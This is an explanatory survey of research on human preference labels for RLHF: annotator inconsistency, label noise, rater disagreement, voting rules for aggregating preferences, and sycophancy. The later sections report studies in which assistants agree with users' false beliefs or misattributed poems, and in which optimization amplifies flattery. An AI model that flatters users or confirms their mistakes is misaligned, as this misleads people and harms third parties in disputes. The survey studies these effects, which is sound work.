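Rest doesn't help a rater who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this line of research to RLHF and sort annotators' responses into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. In each example, one person scored the same reply on different occasions.

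| Type | What lies behind the response | Example and scores | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
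| Measurement artifact | A misread reply or misunderstood task | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still forming | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63, 85 | Use for training |

Four tests have been proposed to tell genuine preferences from other answers. An annotator with a genuine preference should give similar answers when she sees the same item later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and when the two responses swap places. Her answers to different items about the same value should also fit together. Passing all four doesn't prove that she judged the right quality, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also look consistent.

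Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs in PRISM where the same person scored replies to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart. Different replies can deserve different scores, and the replies were the same in only 65 pairs. In 44 of those, the same model had also produced both replies. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

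The 44 cases show that some people score the same reply very differently on different occasions. The split into types is less certain, because the researchers assigned types partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion. Scores may also overstate how inconsistent preference labels are, because a person whose use of a 100-point scale drifts from week to week might still pick the same answer from a pair each time.

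In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it that they judged to differ only in wording. In about 17% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

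For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings were 48 and 49 because the individual differences cancelled out, as random error does. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted annotators' ratings in a common direction, and a larger sample would not remove that difference. Judgments made up on the spot can produce either random or systematic error, depending on whether annotators notice the same details.

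### Does filtering remove noise or people?

One response to annotators who contradict themselves is to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points.

The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the majority on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% may count both sets, which would fit a dataset of about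 150 prompts. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flips about 11%.

The measure of inconsistency divides the spread of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread expected from the same number of her ratings picked at random. It also isn't a retest, because it doesn't compare two ratings of the same request. An annotator who gives 80 to every request about privacy looks consistent, while one who gives 10 to a mild request and 90 to a dangerous one looks inconsistent, although she may have read more carefully.

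Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is directional rather than just symmetric noise. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, because ratings scattered across the scale would lower a person's average if most requests deserve a high rating. But the same correlation would appear if the filter flagged people who distinguish between cases and find many of them harmless. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so filtering would not obviously exclude a particular group, but it could still exclude people who share a view about what is harmful.

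Repeating items would separate these explanations much better, because a careless annotator will contradict herself on a repeated request and a merely discriminating one will not. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the data. Until someone runs this check on the annotators the filter would remove, a developer who uses the filter can't tell whether the resulting labels are cleaner or just stricter.

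### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Wu used a technique from psychology called choice blindness to test how firmly raters hold their choices. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces. The experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons, and most people defended a choice they had not made.

Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH. For four of these pairs, a new page then showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%). One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

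The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because annotation platforms don't normally swap answers and Wu's participants had already made their choice when the swap happened. The justification page also showed only one answer, with no letter to identify it. In 34.5% of swapped trials, the participant's reasons still matched the answer they had originally chosen, while in 21% they matched the swapped answer. Most of the other justifications were too vague to match either. Many participants evidently had real reasons and remembered them, but either missed the swap or didn't bother to object. The result fits the low agreement with HH's own labels, since people are easier to fool about close choices.

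Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked fifteen models, released in 2024 and 2025, to choose an answer, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In these trials, the models could reread their earlier reasoning. When they had given only a choice and no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

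To test how unstable labels affect training, Wu flipped random fractions of HH's 160,800 training labels and trained two reward models on the results. The preferred answer's average lead in score halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for the one with 2 billion. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips and 4.5 points at 30%.

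Wu's two models differed in architecture and training settings as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size on noise tolerance. Larger models may still tolerate more noise, which would fit the image experiments in which more capable networks coped better with random labels.

A good learner's lead should also shrink as flips increase, as when 20% flips cut the ibuprofen lead from 1.0 to 0.57. If a model exactly matched the raters' shares, its lead would halve by 25% flips at the latest. The larger model's lead did not halve until 33%, so part of its apparent robustness may be overconfidence.

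Random flips are also the least damaging kind of corruption. Wu separately flipped the 30% of labels on the pairs that were easiest for the reward model and the 30% on the pairs that were hardest. Flipping the easy pairs left most of the signal intact, whereas flipping the hard ones nearly destroyed it. Flipping hard pairs exaggerates the effect of indecision, because a rater with no preference on a close pair chooses at random rather than reliably picking the worse answer. Still, the results show that developers can tell little about the damage from a dataset's overall error rate unless they also know which comparisons contain the errors.

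A capable learner can correct for scattered mistakes, but when raters have no preference between two responses, there is no majority to find. With unlimited labels, the result would converge on an even split. That split describes the raters correctly, but it doesn't show whether, for example, daily ibuprofen is safe for someone with high blood pressure. The learner would need another source for that, such as its own medical knowledge.

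Real reward models may not learn to score answers as tied. When Wu flipped half of all labels, which leaves no information about what raters preferred, the smaller model's scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer. Wu then used corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted models' scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of options grew.

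## When raters disagree because they want different things

Two raters can choose different answers about ibuprofen even when neither has made a careless mistake. One may not know that ibuprofen can interact with blood pressure tablets, in which case she is wrong and would change her mind if a pharmacist explained it. Or both may know this but disagree about what "more helpful" means in the instructions, with one choosing the answer that best fits the question and the other choosing the answer that leaves the patient safest. Or they may agree on the facts and the instructions but hold different values. One thinks adults should get a direct answer and weigh the risks themselves, while the other thinks a chatbot should lean towards caution.

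Only the rater who doesn't know about the interaction has made an error. A clearer instruction would resolve the difference in interpretation, though someone has to decide what it should say. No amount of explanation, rest or rewording would resolve the difference in values. All three kinds of disagreement can produce the same 60–40 split in the labels, and ordinary reward modeling treats them alike.

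### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged every pair of answers. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each, they disagreed in 24%. Both figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers then looked for the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset. These were the main ones:

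| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes, which fits what Yeh and colleagues found in HH. But the shares may understate error. If a rater skipped the kidney warning because the answer was long, the disagreement could easily be counted under length.

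The list has no category for disagreements about values. The closest category is disagreement over refusals, which was common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, so how much raters disagree about values probably depends a lot on which requests a dataset contains.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, deliberately collected requests of that kind. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. Some of the conversations were about things that mattered to the participants or that people around them would dispute. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. The order of the top ten also changed between random samples of 100 participants, so a single regional shift is weak evidence of a real difference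 between regions.

If everyone in the US sample had to use the same model, even the best choice would have been a participant's favourite, out of up to four on offer, only 45% of the time. Some of that shortfall is random error, since participants didn't always score consistently.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a panel of participants choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the US sample less well than the models chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better models for the sample as a whole than representative panels did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

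### How a single score settles a disagreement

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that she dislikes the friend's fiancé. Answer A says yes, answer B sets out reasons for and against, and answer C declines to advise. Suppose 60% of raters value directness and rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% value tact and rank them B, C, A. None of them makes a mistake, and they all interpret the rating instruction the same way.

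| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Raters prefer A to each of its two rivals by 60 to 40, but B has the highest average win rate. If developers sample the three pairs equally often and fit the Bradley-Terry model, B gets the top score, about 0.31 above A. The reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If a policy starts by giving A and B equally often, training it with β = 0.1 makes it give B about 21 times as often as A.

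Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who she is, what she values or how she reads the instructions. With unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted scores r̂ satisfy:

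r̂(a) > r̂(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b)

BC(a) is the Borda count of answer a, which is its average chance of winning against the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. The proof uses the fact that the fit is best only when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so answers that win more on average must have higher scores.

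There is a case for B winning. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda favours answers with broad acceptance over answers with a narrower majority behind them. B is everybody's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. The classic complaint is that Borda also favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Whether B should win is a question about fairness, and developers who use the standard loss function decide it in B's favour, whether or not they mean to.

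Borda's result can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. A would win if C were left out of the comparisons. A would also win if the data included three paraphrases of it, because its average would then be 54%, against 52% for B. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many near-copies like these. They describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers still have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

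Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the Borda count. If the direct 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Keeping only the majority choice has therefore reversed the result, even though it looks like a step to remove noise.

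*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more reassuring result, that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. The result seems to refer to majorities among the collected labels, which may differ from majorities in the population. If a different random person labels each of the three pairs, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time and A wins both of its own 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

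A reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once. A more flexible reward model, which can score each answer freely, doesn't make this mistake, but its flexibility also makes it follow the Borda count more exactly.

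### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the chance that a rater prefers a to b is:

P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. An answer that half the raters love and half hate should get a large σ, while one that everyone finds mediocre should get a small σ.

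The researchers tested the method on HH, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which objective applies, so the objective is hidden context. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and used them to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The distributional model in this table predicts probabilities for ten score levels.

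| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, single score | 25% | 68% |
| Both, distribution, ranked by mean | 32% | 66% |
| Both, distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of their score distributions, which penalizes an answer that scores very badly on either objective. Learning the distributions did not help by itself. The experiment made the conflict sharper than in the original data, because GPT-3.5 relabeled half of the comparisons with the opposite objective. It also tested only how reward models rank existing answers, not how a policy trained with those models behaves.

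Choosing the 1st percentile is also a way of combining raters, and it gives something close to a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. That seems right for the request about cutting down a stop sign, one of the jailbreaks in the test, but less obviously right for the question about the fiancé. There, using the 1st percentile would count heavily against answer A because 40% of raters rank A last.

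Zhang and colleagues tried the idea on disagreements between real annotators. They measured how well reward models separate pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an ordinary reward model, they treated a small gap between the two scores in a pair as a prediction of disagreement. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. This is some evidence that size doesn't help when a reward model outputs a single number, although these models also had different training data.

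Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-deviation method did a little better at detecting disagreement, scoring 0.55 and 0.57, but predicted raters' choices much less accurately than the ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues' version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly raters prefer an answer, reached 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy. Another version, which predicts the full spread of raters' scores, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 with slightly lower accuracy. These methods improve detection but still miss a lot of disagreement.

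### A reward model for each person

Many disagreements about length and format don't need settling, because each user can have the kind of answer they like. The fiancé example would be easy too if the chatbot knew which raters were direct and which were tactful, because it could give A to the direct raters and B to the tactful ones.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a typical design, in which each person's reward is a mixture of a few shared scoring functions:

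r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · V₁(x, y) + … + w_uK · V_K(x, y)

Here V₁ to V_K are the shared functions, which the learner fits to everybody's labels, and the weights w belong to user u. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Once the shared functions are fitted, a new user needs to supply only enough labels to set a handful of weights. In one test in *PerSPL* (2026), which compares several such methods with a single Bradley-Terry model, each known user has 25 labeled pairs and each new user has 12.

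Predicting an individual's preferences is still hard. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, finds that state-of-the-art reward models "struggle significantly". A better model of one person's choices would also copy her mistakes. For example, it could learn that she dislikes long answers and favor a short one that leaves out a warning about her kidneys.

Not everything can vary from user to user. Some answers, such as instructions for a weapon, affect other people, and a new user needs some default before supplying any labels. Kirk and colleagues add that what one person wants from a chatbot can be incompatible with other people's interests. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, for example, fits a reward model for each person but still needs a "democratic filtering" stage and a jury stage.

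### Who chooses the rule

Suppose a learner can predict exactly which answer every rater would choose from every pair. Its predictions show that 60% of raters rank the fiancé answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. These predictions still don't determine which answer to give if everyone must get the same one.

Some rules also take into account how much people value each option. Suppose the direct raters value A, B and C at 10, 3 and 1, and the tactful raters value them at 1, 10 and 5.

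| Rule | A | B | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average win rate (Borda) | 60% | 70% | B |
| Most majority contests won (Copeland) | 2 | 1 | A |
| Highest average value | 6.4 | 5.8 | A |
| Highest product of values (Nash product) | 4.0 | 4.9 | B |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 1 | 3 | B |
| Replies in proportion to first choices | 60% | 40% | A or B, at random |

The Nash product raises each group's value to the power of that group's share of the population and multiplies the results, so an answer that leaves one group with very little scores low. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues for a rule similar to the one in the last row, in which the policy's behaviour reflects the sizes of the groups.

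More accurate prediction doesn't favour any of these rules over the others, so somebody has to choose one. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that developers can make this choice openly by using a loss function that matches the voting rule they want.

Rules that use values need information that clicks alone don't contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imagined populations, each comparing an answer with an alternative that everyone values at 0. In the first, half the people value the answer at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between the answer and the alternative, so no learner can tell from their clicks whether the answer is better or worse on average.

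Inconsistent choices can reveal a little about how much raters care, because people who barely care which answer they get choose less consistently than people who care a lot. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues about how much average value a policy can lose. It assumes values between 0 and 1 and Bradley-Terry noise, where a higher η means raters more reliably pick the answer they value more. When η is large and each rater supplies one comparison, every method falls short of the best average value by a factor of at least about η/2 in the worst case. RLHF without a KL penalty can fall short by a factor of η or more. More decisive raters therefore make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

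A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the η/2. It trains a policy whose answers would not lose a majority vote to any other policy's answers. In the fiancé example, that policy would always give A.

A capable learner might still infer which rule people would endorse, because its training text contains centuries of argument about voting, fair division and the rights of minorities. It may well have learned that people want poems to suit their own taste but expect the same limits on weapons advice for everyone. If so, a developer might only need to ask it for the rule that people would accept in each situation.

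Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) provide some evidence about what the learner would find. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, they asked US adults to choose the best compromise among three health-service proposals that affected three groups differently. When the Nash product and the highest total favoured different proposals, 54% of responses matched the Nash product and 17% matched the total. With charts to explain the numbers, 67% to 76% matched the Nash product.

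These results are suggestive, but asking for a "compromise" may have favoured the Nash product. Without charts, when both rules favoured the same proposal, people picked it only 42% of the time, against 33% by chance, so many of them probably struggled with the numbers. GPT-4 leaned towards the Nash product even more than people did, but in the simpler scenarios it often did no better than chance when the two rules agreed. That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

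Even with complete information about these results, a model would still have to combine people's conflicting views about rules, because some people reject the most popular one. This is the same problem as combining their conflicting preferences about answers. It may not matter much in practice, since people who disagree bitterly about policy often accept the result of the same election, and they might similarly accept a rule for chatbots. But ordinary preference labels can't show whether they would, because raters are asked which answer they prefer, not which answer they think everyone should get.

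The learner would first need several labels from each identifiable rater to infer an acceptable rule from data. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one label per rater, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is bitterly split. Two comparisons per rater can reveal the mix of rater types under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

It would also need a measure of how strongly people feel, on a scale that means the same thing for different people. PRISM's 100-point ratings provide some of this information, but Kirk and colleagues warn that such scores are harder to compare between people than simple choices are. The time raters take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

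Judgments about the rules themselves would be the hardest to find. People would have to see who gains and who loses under each rule, for requests ranging from poems to politics to weapons, and say which results they could accept if they were on the losing side. Someone would also have to decide whom to ask, and Kirk and colleagues' simulated panels suggest that this choice can change which groups end up worse off.

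## Raters who reward confidence and flattery

Some tastes are so common among raters that changing the panel or the voting rule won't cancel them. In the ibuprofen example, answer A has two advantages that have nothing to do with medicine. It sounds confident, and it is what the person with the sore knee hoped to hear. If most raters like either quality, that preference becomes part of their shared bias.

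A confident tone misleads raters about the facts, so a rater who later learned of the mistake would want to change her label. A preference for agreement is harder to correct, since a rater may choose an agreeable answer she doubts because it seems kinder.

### Confident wording hides mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some texts assertive and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each text was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

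The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written with no instruction about tone, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more. The cautious texts probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. In a separate set of 900 texts, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did, even though other crowdworkers had noticed those errors. Raters may therefore both overlook factual errors and penalize them lightly.

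Some of a reward model's bias toward pleasant prose comes from the model itself rather than the raters. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a 435-million-parameter reward model before and after training it on HH, Anthropic's preference dataset. Before this training, eloquent text scored 1.40 points higher than text whose other features were the same. Training on the human labels reduced this bonus to 0.81. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone still made the model's scores diverge further from the human labels.

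### Agreement in the labels

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters in the helpfulness part of HH preferred answers that agreed with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used a logistic regression on those features to predict which answer the raters chose. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

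Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a rise from 50% to 56% multiplies the policy's odds of giving the favoured answer by about 11.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, that figure rose to 95%. The increase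 probably reflects the missing explanation as much as any tendency to favor agreement.

Nobody was flattering these crowdworkers, because the misconceptions were someone else's. Some crowdworkers may have shared them, and others may have found the false answer well argued. The researchers had picked each false answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and they didn't let the crowdworkers look anything up.

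In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that raters generally reward flattery. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so a study has to check whether the user's claim was valid. They had a language model check the users' claims in three datasets and grade how agreeable each answer was. On 299 test items, the model's judgments matched the human majority's 92% of the time.

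Each figure in this table is the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
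| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. When the answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Unlike the regression, these figures don't control for other qualities, so some of the more agreeable answers may have won because they were better in other ways.

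Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the problem in human preference data is narrower than is usually claimed. This seems right for Community Alignment, which has almost no overall gap, and partly right for HH, where raters favoured agreement less when a moral claim was invalid. In Chatbot Arena, however, the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm.

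The researchers add that even labels that reward agreement for good reasons can teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. A more capable reward model should be less prone to this mistake because it can distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. If raters rewarded agreement only with valid claims, the model would do the same. But if it were trained on Chatbot Arena, it would learn that raters like agreement with invalid moral claims even more than agreement with valid ones.

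### What people think of an assistant that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how sycophantic replies affect users. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read either a GPT-4o reply that took the poster's side or a rewritten reply that agreed with the commenters. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

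In both experiments, people who got the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones, and less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Flattery therefore earned higher ratings from users to the detriment of the other person in the dispute, who did not rate the answers.

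Each participant saw only one version, so these ratings aren't preference labels and don't show how often people would choose flattery over a franker answer shown beside it. The non-flattering chatbot in the live experiment was also quite harsh, with instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being condemned, and tactful disagreement might have done better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, which again found that a single flattering interaction made people less willing to repair a conflict.

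### How optimization amplifies the taste

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such preferences makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider requests that signal a false belief. For instance, the person with the sore knee might write that daily ibuprofen is surely fine with their blood pressure tablets. Let A = 1 for an answer that agrees with this and A = 0 for one that corrects it. Let t be the optimization strength, which is 1/β for the KL penalty β used earlier. The best policy under the usual RLHF objective then changes the rate of agreement by:

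change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(t·r)) / E[e^(t·r)]

The covariance and the average are both over the starting policy's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have higher values of e^(t·r) on average than correcting ones, and training then makes agreement more common. If it is negative, training makes agreement rarer. Because every answer here either agrees or corrects, the formula can be rewritten in terms of odds:

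odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × m₁ / m₀

Here m₁ is the average of e^(t·r) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers.

Suppose 62% of raters prefer agreement, so every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. At strength 4, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. A policy that agreed 10% of the time before training now agrees 45% of the time, while one that started at 1% rises only to 7%.

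| Agreement before training | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 13% |

A capable policy has an advantage here. If it knows that ibuprofen can interact with blood pressure tablets and nearly always tells the user so, training has few agreeing answers to amplify. But harder optimization shrinks this advantage. At strength 10 (equivalent to the β of 0.1 used earlier), the policy that started out flattering 1% of the time ends up doing so most of the time.

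Assistants do not always correct a user's mistake, even when they can give the right answer. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to analyze famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet, using only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked. The assistants still often repeated the wrong attribution without correcting it. A capable model may therefore start out agreeing with users more often than its knowledge would suggest.

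The calculation also assumes that all answers of one kind score the same, and a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. For example, suppose agreeing answers all score 1 and correcting answers score 0, except for the best-worded one in a hundred, which scores 3. If the policy starts at 50% agreement, agreement rises to 70% at strength 1 but falls to 3% at strength 4, because strong optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, which are corrections. A capable policy could benefit from this because it can write better corrections, but it can also write better flattery, and exceptionally charming agreement would have the opposite effect.

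### Where the reward gap comes from

Under weak optimization, exceptional answers matter less, and only the average scores determine the direction:

change in agreement rate ≈ t · p(1 − p) · gap

Here p is the starting rate of agreement. The gap, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap, is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. To trace it back to the raters, they consider only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. For each pair they take the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing answer, and then they average:

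B = average of log[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, B equals the mean reward gap. If 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every mixed pair, both are about 0.5.

The share of votes for agreement isn't enough to predict whether optimization will increase agreement. B depends on log-odds, so raters' clear rejection of the worst flattery can outweigh their mild preference for the rest. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but B is about −0.1, so weak optimization reduces agreement.

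The result assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so the gap comes from the raters' preferences and not from the model's failure to fit them.

Real reward models don't fit the preference data perfectly, but the bias can remain. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error in the predicted chance that agreement wins, and all the actual and predicted chances lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average and the chances lie between 10% and 90%, the error can reduce the gap by at most 0.22, so a B of 0.5 would still leave a gap of at least 0.28.

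### How often reward models prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and to correct any mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

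The share was similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. This is consistent with the theory, in which fitting the labels more closely doesn't remove their bias. But the three models also differ in architecture and training data, and all are small by current standards.

The instructions may also have affected the style of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that answers agreeing with the user may have won because they sounded more encouraging or less hedged, and they didn't control for length. In some of the questions they list, the user suggests the correct answer, and one question asks for the assistant's favourite colour, so agreement isn't always a fault. If such questions count towards the 30% to 40%, that share overstates how often the models rewarded a false belief.

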